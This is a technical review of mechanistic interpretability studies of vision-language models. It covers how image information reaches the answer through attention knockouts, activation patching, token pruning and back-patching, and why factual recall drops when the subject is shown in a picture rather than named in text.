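A model can also attend strongly to the wrong part of a picture. In an example from Song and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 was asked "What type of plane is this?" about a photo of an aircraft. The useful clue was a logo, and the model's attention to it grew with depth, but the model also attended strongly to irrelevant areas, such as the tail, throughout its layers. Song and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 images in which they had marked the relevant and irrelevant regions.

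Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, replaced some of the attention scores in chosen layers with random noise. They did this in every layer but the first of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the model's scores on seven benchmarks changed by between −0.4 and +1.2 points. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they did this only in layers 18–23 and again saw little or no drop in performance.

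Models may still need the image at layers where replacing the attention scores with random ones has little effect. With random scores, the text tokens still receive a mixture of the image tokens' content in arbitrary proportions, whereas a knockout gives them none. The experiment shows that the precise attention weights often matter little, which is a good reason not to assume that a model uses the image at the layer where attention to it peaks.

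### Discarding the image tokens

If a model doesn't use the image tokens after some layer, discarding them there saves time. FastV, a 2024 method, popularised this idea. After layer 2, it drops the half of LLaVA's image tokens that received the least attention, with little loss of accuracy. This shows that many of the tokens are redundant, but it doesn't show that LLaVA stops using the image by layer 2, because the other half remain.

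Discarding all the image tokens is a stronger test than discarding some. Zhang and colleagues removed every image token from the last 20 of the 40 layers in LLaVA-1.6-13B. Accuracy did not fall, and the model took about 40% less time to answer. The time saved is large because the inputs averaged 2,022 image tokens and only 11 question tokens.

In work from June 2026, Suharitdamrong and colleagues discarded the video and sound after layer 26 of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's 36 layers, and the question's tokens, apart from the answer options, after layer 29. Accuracy on questions about what happens in a video stayed at 46.6%. On a visual counting task that they had not used to choose the layers, accuracy fell from 43.9% to 42.9%. Processing the prompt took about 9% less time.

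These tests set an upper limit on the layer by which the text tokens have finished collecting information from the image. If removing the image tokens after layer 20 changes nothing, the text tokens must have collected enough by then, but they could have finished at layer 12. The tests also can't show where the collecting began. Finding that requires withholding the image from the first layer up to progressively later ones, as Palacios and colleagues did.

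For answers longer than a word, it also matters how far into the answer the model needs the image. In Kaduri and colleagues' experiments, the model's descriptions barely changed when the image was unavailable above layer 40, but the model retrieved details from the image at layers 20–40 for one word after another. Discarding the image tokens from the upper layers is therefore safer than discarding them from every layer once the answer has begun. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) varies both layer and timing by blocking access to the image from a chosen layer upwards or from a chosen word of the answer onwards. It compares accuracy with that of a run that differs only in the block, which separates how high in the stack a model needs the image from how far into its answer.

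## By what route does the image reach the answer?

Knockouts show which attention connections a model can answer without, but not how image information normally travels. Suppose the last token can't attend to the photo of the green banana and the model still answers "Green". The colour may normally reach the last token through the question's tokens, or the model may have used that route only because the direct one was blocked.

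In a LLaVA-style model that receives the image before the question, the colour can reach the last token by two main routes. On the direct pathway, the last token gets the colour by attending to the image tokens. On the text-mediated pathway, a question token such as "banana" first takes in the colour, and the last token gets it by attending to that question token. A test can show which pathway a model normally uses only if it blocks neither.

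### Swapping hidden states between two photos

Activation patching tests whether chosen tokens hold information from the image that later layers use. The researcher runs the model on an image of a yellow banana and saves the hidden states. The researcher then asks the same question about an image of a green banana, but after one layer replaces the hidden states of the chosen tokens with the saved ones. The later layers run as usual. If the answer changes to "Yellow", those tokens contained the colour information at that layer, and the later layers used it.

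Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, measure the effect with a restoration score:

score = (P_patched − P_green) / (P_yellow − P_green)

The P values are the probabilities of the answer "Yellow" in the patched run, the normal green run and the normal yellow run. If these are 0.47, 0.02 and 0.92, the score is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5, so the patch produced half the change that a yellow banana would have. Salazar and colleagues use only image pairs for which the model answers correctly without patching.

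Patching the image tokens, the question tokens and the last token separately gives each a curve of scores across the layers. The image information always starts in the image tokens and ends in the last token, so the informative part of the curves is in between. On the direct pathway, the effect passes straight from the image tokens to the last token, and the question tokens score about 0 at every layer. On the text-mediated pathway, the question tokens' score rises as the image tokens' score falls, and the last token's score rises in later layers.

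As with knockouts, patching the question tokens at a single layer can understate their role, because they can take in the green photo's colour again at the next layer. Salazar and colleagues therefore also patched them at every layer at once. The question tokens then carry one answer and the image tokens another, and the model's output shows which set has more influence.

### Three tasks, two routes

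The main experiments tested Qwen3-VL-4B on three tasks. In recognition, the model names an object. In spatial relations, it gives one object's position relative to another. In localisation, it gives an object's position in the picture as a whole.

Each task had 400 synthetic images of coloured shapes on a white background, so the researchers could change one thing at a time, such as turning a circle into a star. They also used photos. For recognition, they took questions from Neo and colleagues, such as "What is the person holding?", and paired photos of different objects. For the other two tasks, they mirrored each photo so that "left" became "right".

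The table shows how often the answer followed the question tokens when these tokens were patched at every layer. In all other cases, the answer followed the image.

| Task | Images | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recognition | Photos | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Spatial relations | Synthetic | 98.0% | 79.5% | 100% |
| Spatial relations | Photos | 91.4% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
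| Localisation | Synthetic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Localisation | Photos | 89.9% | 85.1% | 94.1% |

Models of very different sizes use the direct pathway for recognition and the text-mediated pathway for spatial relations. The sample for recognition in photos is small, at 61 pairs for the 4B model, but the result is lopsided enough that this doesn't matter much.

Patching one layer at a time gave the same result. For recognition, patching the question tokens had no effect at any layer, and the object's identity moved from the image tokens to the last token in the later layers. For spatial relations, the information moved from the image tokens to the question tokens in the intermediate layers. After that, patching the image tokens no longer changed the answer.

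Localisation used the direct pathway on synthetic images and the text-mediated pathway on photos. Salazar and colleagues suggest this is because a photo contains other objects, so the model has to find the right one before it can say where it is, while a lone shape on a white background requires no search. InternVL3.5-4B did the same, but LLaVA-1.5-7B used the text-mediated pathway for both kinds of image, so the effect of image type depends on the model.

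### The prompt can change the route

For recognition, the model relied more on the text-mediated pathway when the prompt listed the possible answers, as in "Answer only with circle, square, star, triangle". With these prompts, patching the question tokens in the middle layers often changed the answer. The model recognised the synthetic shapes perfectly with either prompt, so difficulty does not explain the change. Rewording the question without adding options left the main pathway unchanged in all three tasks.

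The likely reason is that when the prompt lists the options, the model can add information from the image to the option words. At the word "star", for example, it can attend to the picture and take in whether there is a star. This fits what Testa and colleagues found for video, where models took in the content mainly at the answer options.

The order of the image and question in the prompt matters even more. If the question comes first, the causal mask prevents its tokens from attending to the image, so the last token has to get the image's content from the image tokens or from the few markers that follow them. Abhinandan and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3-VL-8B. With the question first, blocking the last token from attending to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, while blocking it from attending to the question did not lower it. With the image first, accuracy fell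 only when the last token was blocked from attending to the question.

By their account, question-first prompts get poorer answers because hundreds of image tokens separate the question from the last token. The loss of the text-mediated pathway may be a second cause, particularly for questions about relations. They also note that *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used activation patching to trace the problem to a narrow region in the middle of the network, roughly where image information would otherwise pass to the question tokens.

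### What a model needs, what it uses and what would be enough

Salazar and colleagues then blocked each route in Qwen3-VL-4B at all layers. To test whether the question tokens alone contain enough information for the answer, they also gave the model an image of random noise and replaced the question tokens' hidden states at every layer with those from a run on the real image. They included only questions that the model normally answers correctly.

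| Task | Images | Pathway in use | Change when the last token can't attend to the image | Change when question tokens can't attend to the image | Accuracy with a noise image and patched question tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | Direct | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Recognition | Photos | Direct | +1.4 | −2.7 | 81.9% |
| Spatial relations | Synthetic | Text-mediated | 0.0 | −10.5 | 100% |
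| Spatial relations | Photos | Text-mediated | −1.5 | −34.9 | 94.9% |
| Localisation | Synthetic | Direct | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Localisation | Photos | Text-mediated | +3.6 | −18.3 | 95.8% |

The changes are in percentage points. The recognition rows are surprising because patching shows that the answer follows the image tokens, yet the model does just as well when the last token can't attend to them. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the model then falls back on the text-mediated pathway. The last column supports this, because the question tokens contained enough information to identify the object in most cases. The noise caused some of the failures, since accuracy on photos rose to 91.7% when a plain black image replaced it.

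A knockout tests whether the model needs a route. Patching between two real images tests whether the model uses the route when nothing is blocked, and patching into a run with a ruined image tests whether the route would be enough on its own. For recognition, Qwen3-VL-4B uses the direct pathway but does not need it. The text-mediated pathway would usually be enough, but the model does not use it.

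These results support the idea that Zhang and colleagues disagreed with Neo and colleagues about the direct pathway partly because the two groups asked different kinds of question. Many of Zhang and colleagues' questions listed options or asked about positions, which favours the text-mediated pathway. Neo and colleagues' questions ask for an object's name, and Qwen3-VL-4B followed the image tokens on 97% of them.

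Both groups also relied on knockouts, which test whether a model needs a pathway. Zhang and colleagues showed that LLaVA could do without the direct pathway, but it may still use that pathway when nothing is blocked. In Neo and colleagues' tests, blocking the direct pathway lowered performance, so the fallback must not have fully compensated for the loss.

Even if a model stays accurate when researchers discard the image tokens after a certain layer, its later layers may still use those tokens when they are available.

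### Three reasons for caution

The first problem is that Salazar and colleagues never patched or blocked the special tokens that mark turns in the conversation. Several of these tokens stand between the question and the last token in Qwen's prompt, and they can attend to the image. If one of them carried the object's identity from the image to the last token, patching the question tokens would change nothing, and neither would blocking the last token from the image. Salazar and colleagues found this result for recognition, but it could occur without the model switching routes. They mention the special tokens as a possible detour when explaining why blocking the last token from the question did so little harm. Blocking the last token and the special tokens from the image at the same time would test this explanation for recognition too.

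LLaVA-1.5-7B also fits the account less well. According to the patching results, it uses the direct pathway for recognition. But when its question tokens couldn't attend to the image, accuracy on synthetic shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with a black image. Blocking the last token's access lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points. If the shape's identity travels directly, the question tokens must use the image for something else. They may, for example, carry the information that a picture is present. That would also explain why Kaduri and colleagues' model produced apologies instead of descriptions of the photos. A large loss after a knockout therefore doesn't prove that the answer travelled along the blocked route.

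The restoration score can also hide a minor route because it uses probabilities. Suppose the direct pathway adds 8 to the score of "Green" relative to "Yellow", before the model converts scores into probabilities, and the text-mediated pathway adds 4, for a total of 12. Patching the question tokens with the yellow run turns the 4 into −4, leaving 8 − 4 = 4 in favour of "Green". With only two possible answers, the probability of "Yellow" is then 1 / (1 + e⁴), or about 0.02, and the restoration score is also about 0.02. The question tokens seem irrelevant even though they supplied a third of the evidence.

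Measuring the scores themselves would avoid this. In the example, the difference moves from 12 to 4, on a range from 12 to −12, which is a third of the way. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses such a measure, although with noise instead of a second image. It corrupts all image tokens before the first layer, restores one component at a time to its normal state, and records

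indirect effect = Δ_patched − Δ_corrupt

where Δ is the score of the correct answer minus that of an incorrect one. Because the image is ruined, this design finds components that can bring the answer back, and it may find a fallback route. Combining its measure with pairs of real images would show whether both pathways contribute to the same answer.

### Where the question stores an object's position

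If spatial information passes through the question, particular words in the question should carry it. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, asked models whether one object was to the left or right of another, then swapped hidden states between runs on a photo and its mirror image. Swapping the image tokens changed the answer only in the early layers. Swapping all text tokens, including the last, changed it from the middle layers onwards, while swapping just the words for the two objects changed it only in a narrow band of middle layers. The word for an object therefore seems to hold that object's position for a few layers, after which the information has passed to later tokens.

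They then tried to isolate the position. For each object, they placed a picture of it in each of 16 cells of a grid and recorded the hidden state of the object's name. Subtracting the average over all cells removes what the hidden states have in common, such as the meaning of "dog":

position vector = state for this cell − average state over all cells

Averaging these vectors over many objects gave one vector per cell. Adding the vector for one side to an object's name and subtracting the vector for the opposite side reversed about 64% of left/right answers in the median model of the 11 tested, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length.

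The researchers scaled each vector to five times the length of the hidden state it was added to, which probably explains why even random vectors reversed so many answers. The experiment shows that position vectors can control the answer, but the mirror-image swaps are better evidence of what the model normally does, because they use only hidden states that real photos produce.

Two further results help explain the fallback. Object names carried position vectors even when the question was only whether the objects were in the image, so models copy some image information into the question that isn't needed there. The words that carry the information also vary. When Kang and colleagues left a backpack in place and exchanged the colours in the picture, swapping the hidden states of the colour words changed the answer, but swapping that of "backpack" did not.

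### Layout in the image tokens

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about spatial questions. They showed Qwen2-VL-7B three coloured squares in a row or column and asked for the colour of the square on a given side of another. The model mainly used layout information already in the image tokens when they left the vision encoder.

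The background also carried this information. Linear probes trained to tell the left, middle and right squares apart gave consistent answers on strips of background above and below each square. The researchers then swapped the left and right strips between two images in a way that changed only the layout information, not the colours, and the model named the colour on the wrong side. Swapping only the tokens of the squares did not reliably have this effect.

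One experiment tested whether the language model could work out the layout for itself by removing layout information from the image tokens. Each square's tokens were replaced with those of a same-coloured square that had been alone in the middle of an image, and the background tokens were taken from an empty image. Accuracy fell sharply but stayed above chance. Swapping the squares' tokens now did change the answer, in layers 11–20. The language model had apparently built its own record of the squares' order, but this record normally plays a secondary role.

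The paper's "dual mechanisms" are two sources of layout information, the vision encoder and the language model. They are different from the direct and text-mediated pathways, which are routes to the last token. In both cases, though, damaging the main mechanism reveals a backup.

Salazar and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Kang and colleagues to the task. Deciding whether a dog is left or right of a cat requires comparing two objects, whereas naming the colour of a square ends in looking up an attribute, which the last token can do directly. This is plausible, and it would also explain why exchanging the strips still changed the answer at about layer 23 of 28, long after the handover expected in a text-mediated task.

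The layout information from the encoder matters in ordinary photos too. Cui and colleagues strengthened it in all image tokens by adding the directions their probes had learned. This corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's spatial errors and 40.2% of Gemma-3-4B's, compared with 13.1% and 9.6% for random directions. They chose the strength separately for each question, which makes the percentages optimistic, but they did the same for the random directions.

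### When the image tokens change with the question

On both pathways, the image tokens hold information that other tokens read. When the image comes before the question, the image tokens can't attend to the question, so it can't affect them. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) reports that image tokens do change with the question, but in its experiments the question came first, so the image tokens could attend to it.

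One study tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B on pictures of a few coloured shapes. A question such as "What shapes are above the green square?" makes one shape relevant and another irrelevant. A linear probe on the shapes' image tokens could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant shapes in the early layers, but its accuracy peaked in the middle to late layers. When a plain description of the picture replaced the question, the probe's accuracy stayed at chance in every layer.

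The researchers averaged the difference between the tokens of relevant and irrelevant shapes into a vector. Adding this vector to an irrelevant shape's tokens could also change the answer. For example, when asked how many green shapes there were, the model could then count a blue cross as green. These interventions succeeded about 60% of the time for counting questions and nearly always for yes/no and spatial questions. Vectors from synthetic pictures also worked on photos.

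In later layers, the image tokens came to emphasise the attributes the question was about. Telling the model to focus on shape strengthened the shape information in each object's tokens, and telling it to focus on colour did the same for colour. To test whether this change affected the answer, Song, Lepori and Pavlick froze the relevant object's tokens from a given layer onwards. The model became less confident in the correct answer, even when the freezing began in the last layers.

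Freezing blocks all changes to the image tokens, including those unrelated to the question, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the sharper attributes. Repeating the test with the image first would show how much of the drop remains when the question can't influence the image tokens. The result is solid evidence that image tokens take part in the processing when the question precedes them, but it doesn't apply to the image-first prompts used for most findings on the two pathways.

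Image tokens may also change little even when they can attend to the question, as they can in PaliGemma-3B, although the question comes after the image. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) replaced the hidden states of that model's image tokens in the last three of 18 layers with those from layers 2–4, and the output barely changed. They infer that the image tokens stay nearly constant. However, the model may have finished using the image tokens before those last layers, in which case almost any replacement would have little effect. Replacing the hidden states in the middle layers had a somewhat larger effect.

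### One layer or an average over routes?

Long and colleagues assign each model a single layer, but image information moves at different layers for recognition questions and spatial ones. In recognition, the decisive transfer is from the image tokens to the last token, in the late layers. In spatial relations, image information first moves to the question tokens in the intermediate layers, and then from there to the last token. A layer calculated from a mixture of questions is an average over these routes.

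Reading text in images may add variation. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) compared hidden states for photos with those for copies with the writing erased. The layers most sensitive to the writing were at a relative depth of about 0.5 in Qwen3-VL and 0.06–0.25 in Phi-4 and InternVL3.5, and the exact layer varied between datasets.

Long and colleagues found similar layers across six benchmarks, which seems to count against this objection, but the benchmarks may agree because they mostly use one route. All six used yes/no or multiple-choice questions. A multiple-choice prompt lists the possible answers, and this is the change that moved recognition to the text-mediated pathway. A yes/no question usually names the thing to check, which may have the same effect. Open questions that ask for an object's name would better test whether the layer is a property of the model rather than of the question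 format.

The best defence of a single layer is that the hypothesis concerns only the last token. Whether the colour comes from the image tokens or from the word "banana", the last token could start to receive it at the same layer. The visual integration point would then mark that layer for both routes.

Some evidence fits this reply. Cui and colleagues replaced the last token's hidden state in Qwen2-VL-7B with one from a run with different colours and a different question. Replacing it at layers up to 19 left the answer unchanged. Replacing it at layers 20–22 made the model choose the position that was correct in the other run, and from layer 23 it made the model give the other run's colour. Long and colleagues put the integration point of the closely related Qwen2.5-VL-7B at layer 18, just before these changes.

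The match is less exact than it looks. The two runs had different questions, and if the reference square is in the middle, the word "left" or "right" is enough to identify the position. The information arriving at layers 20–22 could therefore come from the text, in which case the first clear image content arrives at layer 23. Patching the last token also tends to detect when the token finishes receiving information, not when it starts. If the token has received half of the information by layer 15, a patch there can fail because the token still receives the rest from the original image.

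A common onset would also mean less than the hypothesis suggests. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the representations of objects' names contained the objects' positions at around layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and layer 17 in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. For these questions, the model finds the objects and records where they are before that information reaches the last token. The onset at the last token would be the point where the model starts to assemble its answer, and much of the image processing would happen in earlier layers.

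Long and colleagues' method could settle whether the two routes share an onset layer, if the gap were calculated separately for open recognition questions and for questions about spatial relations in the same model. If both gaps open at the same layer, the model begins to use the image at a single layer even though the image reaches the answer by two routes.

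## What happens when image information arrives late?

If a vision-language model can use an image's content only after a certain layer, any step that depends on that content has to happen in the layers above it. This hardly matters when the model only has to report what it sees, such as the colour of a banana. It should matter for a photo of the Eiffel Tower with the question "When was this tower built?", because the model has to recognise the tower before it can recall the date. If recognition takes until layer 20 of 32, only 12 layers are left for recalling the date.

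Models should therefore do worse on such two-step questions when the subject appears in a picture than when the question names it. They should do better if the image's content is available at earlier layers.

Text-only models have a similar problem with questions such as "Who is the mother of the inventor of transistors?" *Hopping Too Late* (2024) reports that they work out the first step in the lower layers and the second in the upper ones. Copying hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones often produced the right answer, which suggests that the upper layers lack some facts the lower layers can supply.

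### Facts about people and places in pictures

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues tested the first prediction in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024). They built PopVQA, a set of 15,395 pictures of well-known people, landmarks, paintings and logos, with at least two factual questions about each. They asked each model to name the subject of every picture and kept only the subjects it named correctly. The model then answered each question about those subjects in two forms, such as "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?" and, with his photo, "Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?"

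| Model | Subjects named correctly | Accuracy with the name | Accuracy with the picture | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 45.3% | 27.6% | 18 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, SigLIP encoder | 660 | 37.7% | 20.1% | 18 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, CLIP encoder | 844 | 37.8% | 21.6% | 16 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 65.6% | 53.4% | 12 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6% | 43.3% | 4 |

Every model lost accuracy on subjects it could name. When asked for a spouse, parent or child, models often named the person in the picture instead. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the person's identity became available with too few layers left to look up the relative.

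Pictures can also contain clues to the answer, such as a national shirt that suggests a footballer's native language. Qwen2-VL scored higher on paintings when given the picture (44.5%) than when given the name (27.6%). Such clues raise the picture scores, so the loss in recall may be larger than the table shows.

### How late is recognition?

To see when recognition happens, Cohen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to name the subject of one picture, but at one layer they replaced the hidden states of its image tokens with those from another picture. When the two subjects were of different types, such as a person and a logo, the model always named the second subject if the swap came at layer 14 or earlier. As they moved the swap to later layers, the answers switched abruptly to the first subject at around layer 20 of 32. In the two LLaVA-MORE models, the switch came at layers 17 and 24.

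Attention knockout gave similar results. Blocking the text tokens from attending to the image in the last third of the layers made little difference, but blocking them from the middle layer onward made recognition fail.

These layers are much higher than layer 8, where Palacios and colleagues found the most damage in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The type of question may explain the difference, since Salazar and colleagues found that an object's identity can stay in the image tokens until late layers when a model only has to name the object. Cohen and colleagues ran their swaps only on requests to name the subject, so the swaps may not show when the identity arrives for a question about the subject's spouse.

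Another experiment tested whether the model could have recognised the subject sooner, by holding the image tokens at their state from an early layer until layer 20. LLaVA-1.5-7B named more subjects with every extra layer of processing the image tokens received. The LLaVA-MORE models needed less processing, and even with the image tokens held at their input state, they still named almost half of the subjects with the SigLIP encoder and over 30% with CLIP.

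The drop in accuracy was slightly larger for subjects that a model can recognise from early states than for other subjects (18.2 points against 15.4 with CLIP, and 18.3 against 17.0 with SigLIP). It should have been smaller if late recognition causes the drop. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the subject's identity is present in the image tokens early but reaches the question tokens only in the middle layers.

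When given the subject's name, the models were also more accurate on subjects they recognised early, so their accuracy on those subjects had further to fall. Relative to accuracy with the name, it fell by 41% for early subjects and 44% for late ones with CLIP, and by 44% and 50% with SigLIP. This slightly favours the timing explanation, but the differences are small.

### Which models lose facts

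Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism in *Too Late to Recall* (2025). When a text model processes the words "Eiffel Tower", feed-forward networks in the early layers add facts about the tower to the hidden states of those words. If a vision-language model identifies the subject of a picture only in its middle layers, fewer layers remain to process that information, and the early networks that would have added the facts have already run.

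Researchers compared 14 vision-language models with the text-only models they were built on. If a model had no separate text-only version, they apparently compared its answers when given the picture with its answers when given the subject's name. Each model answered 1,000 questions about Wikipedia pictures whose subjects it could name. Eleven models did worse with the picture. Scores fell most for the LLaVA-style models, while several others fell only 2–5 percentage points. Scores for two Gemma 3 models did not drop, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained 4 points.

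The researchers attribute the difference to training. Gemma 3 learned from images and text together, and Qwen2.5-VL had far more image training than the LLaVA models. The models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that training is the cause.

Linear probes showed a matching difference inside the models. The probes used the average hidden state of the question tokens to identify which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed. Accuracy in the LLaVA models was poor in the early layers and rose sharply from the middle layers on, whereas in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B it was high at every layer.

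Venhoff and colleagues also estimated which parts of each model mattered for recalling facts. The text models relied on early layers at the entity's name and on middle-to-late layers at the last token. When given pictures, Gemma and Qwen relied on both, with the image tokens in place of the name, but the LLaVA models relied only on the last token.

Five of the 14 models also have a visual integration point chosen by Long and colleagues.

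| Model | Relative depth of visual integration point | Accuracy with the name | Accuracy with the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.28 | 30% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.30 | 36% | 31% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.54 | 40% | 40% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.56 | 46% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.64 | 30% | 28% |

The two models with the earliest integration points lose the most. If a late integration point left too few layers for recall, the models at the bottom of the table should lose the most. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the table suggests that the integration point is not where image content becomes available for further steps. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an object's identity is readable at the question tokens long before layer 18. Long and colleagues' measure covers only the last token, so it would miss this.

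### Supplying the information earlier

Venhoff and colleagues tested the second prediction on three LLaVA models. For each one, they took 100 questions that the text model had answered correctly and the LLaVA model had not. They copied the outputs of the text model's early feed-forward networks at the entity's name into the LLaVA model's early layers. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions.

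They consider this strong evidence for their mechanism, but the copied outputs came from a run that included the name, and those outputs would also help a model that had only a vague representation of the subject. The 35% figure is also optimistic. It comes from the best-performing range of layers, and the method picks the insertion position that most favours the text model's answer, which was correct on all these questions.

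Back-patching copies the image tokens' hidden states from later layers into earlier layers of the same model. This is a cleaner test because it adds no information that the model hadn't already extracted from the image. It corrected only 13% of the answers.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, tried back-patching on a wider range of tasks with Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. They made image and text versions of five tasks: counting, arithmetic, naming the colour of an object by its position, recalling facts, and judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral. The text version of the counting task used a list of words such as "book tree book cup".

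Nikankin and colleagues first found a "circuit" for each version of the task, a small set of attention heads and feed-forward neurons that accounts for over 80% of the model's performance. They split each circuit into the parts that process the data (the image or the list), the question and the last token. After correction for chance, the image and text circuits shared only 12% of their components at the question and 38% at the last token. Yet swapping the question and last-token parts between the circuits lowered performance only slightly, so different components must perform much the same function. Swapping the data parts lowered performance to the level of randomly chosen components. They conclude that the accuracy gap arises mainly from how the models process the image tokens.

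In later layers, the image tokens became more similar to the matching text. Copying these later states into earlier layers raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the accuracy gap between image and text. The researchers chose the best layers for each model and task and do not mention testing that choice on new questions, so the true gain is probably smaller.

Back-patching also gives the image tokens extra processing, which might help regardless of timing. As a control, the researchers back-patched the text versions too, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. Extra processing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

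But factual recall, the task the timing explanation was developed for, hardly improved. Qwen gained 0.3 points against a gap of 5.4, Pixtral 2.4 against 38.4, and Gemma 1.8 against 14.2. For Qwen and Gemma, the text control did better in more than half of the cases.

Gemma-3-12B's gap of 14.2 points seems to contradict the gap of zero that Venhoff and colleagues found for the same model. The results probably differ because Venhoff and colleagues discarded pictures whose subject the model couldn't name, while Nikankin and colleagues describe no such step. Some of the 14.2 points may therefore come from the model failing to recognize the subject, which back-patching may be unable to fix.

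### Late attention in PaliGemma

In a small study from November 2026, Shanbhag and colleagues argue that PaliGemma-3B processes the text first and retrieves image information only in its last layers. They used 100–200 images and mainly one question, "How many objects are in the image?"

Part of the evidence is that the last token's attention to the image peaks at layer 16, near the top of the 18-layer stack. However, the reported values can't be simple averages over the 1,024 image tokens. Attention weights add up to 1, so such an average can't exceed 1/1,024, or about 0.00098, but the reported peak is 0.0013.

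In their patching experiment, putting early image-token states into the last layers barely changed the output. This doesn't settle the matter, because the model may have stopped using the image tokens by then. Inserting states from a different image would test this, since the answer should change only if the model still uses those tokens. The study reports no such control. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B and two LLaVA-NeXT models and found that replacing the image tokens' computations did little harm in many early and late layers but much more in the middle layers. This suggests that those models stop using the image tokens before the last layers.

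When Shanbhag and colleagues disabled the 20 attention heads that attended most to the image, the share of accurate captions fell from 83% to 66%. Accuracy on questions stayed at 68%, which suggests that answers don't depend on those heads retrieving the image.

PaliGemma is also a poor guide to LLaVA-style models because its image tokens can attend to the prompt. Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024), in *PaliGemma*, allowed this so that the image tokens could adapt to the task. Shanbhag and colleagues also tested Qwen2-VL-2B and found that its image tokens did not attend to the text after them. They interpret this as a lack of integration, but the causal mask prevents such attention whatever the model has learned.

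### Later or just poorer?

Image information may be poorer as well as later. A model's representation of Robin Williams from an image might be good enough for it to name him but too weak for it to recall facts about his family. Keeping only subjects that the model can name does not rule this out, and neither do the probes, since a weak representation could also take more layers to become readable.

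Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors of four models by cause in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*. They counted a subject as recognised if the model said "yes" to the right name and "no" to three wrong ones. On 14.4–21.0% of PopVQA questions, the model recognised the subject and answered wrongly, but answered correctly once the question included the name. On about another 37%, it recognised the subject but answered wrongly even with the name. Late recognition could therefore explain only a minority of the errors.

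The four models included Gemma-3-12B, which showed no average loss in Venhoff and colleagues' tests, though an average can hide losses on some questions if the picture helps on others. The yes/no check is easier than naming a subject unprompted, so models may have passed it for subjects they recognised only weakly. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pass the check with a representation too coarse to answer the factual question.

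In newer models, recognition itself seems to be the main problem. Min, Kim and colleagues studied four models that write out their reasoning before answering (*Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, 2026). In 76.3% of the wrong answers, the model had mistaken the subject for something else, and giving it the correct name fixed 84.9% of these errors. Late recognition is least likely to affect such models, though, because once a model has written "Eiffel Tower", it processes those words in every layer, starting with the first.

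Venhoff and colleagues tested this remedy by asking models to describe the picture and identify its subject before answering. Pixtral-12B's accuracy rose from 36% to 48%, slightly above the 45% its text model reached with similar prompting. LLaVA-1.5-7B's fell from 19% to 18%. Pixtral must have extracted enough from the pictures to identify many of the subjects. But writing the name both makes the identity clearer and makes it available from the first layer, and either effect could explain the gain.

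Back-patching separates the two explanations better, because it can't add anything that the model failed to extract from the picture. Its small gains on factual questions suggest that timing accounts for only part of the loss, although the gains may be small for other reasons, such as early layers handling states from later layers badly.

A more direct test would take the text version of a question, which names the subject clearly, and delay the name. Researchers could hold the tokens of "Eiffel Tower" at their input state until a middle layer and then let the model process them normally. If accuracy fell to the level seen with pictures, lateness alone could explain why the model does worse with pictures. Asking the model to repeat the name would show whether the delay had made it unreadable.

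## Does the layer change with the model and its training?

Long and colleagues describe the visual integration point as an intrinsic property of the model. This layer could depend on the model's design, the text that the language model learned from, or its later training on images. Developers could move the layer by training the model differently, unless the design fixes it.

### Model size

Long and colleagues report that all three sizes of Gemma-3 they tested begin to use the image for their answers at about 60% of their depth. Calculated from their layer counts, the figure is 54–59%, but the difference is too small to matter because the layers were chosen by eye.

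Larger Gemma-3 models seem to spread the same steps over more layers. The layer at which the model begins to use the image rises from 20 in the 4B model to 35 in the 27B, while its relative depth hardly changes. If a model needed a fixed number of layers before it could use an image, the 27B model would also begin near layer 20, at a relative depth of 0.32.

This may not hold for other model families. The knockouts in *Read Together, Answer Apart* did the most damage at a lower relative depth in Gemma-4-E2B than in Gemma-4-12B, though the two models may differ in more than size.

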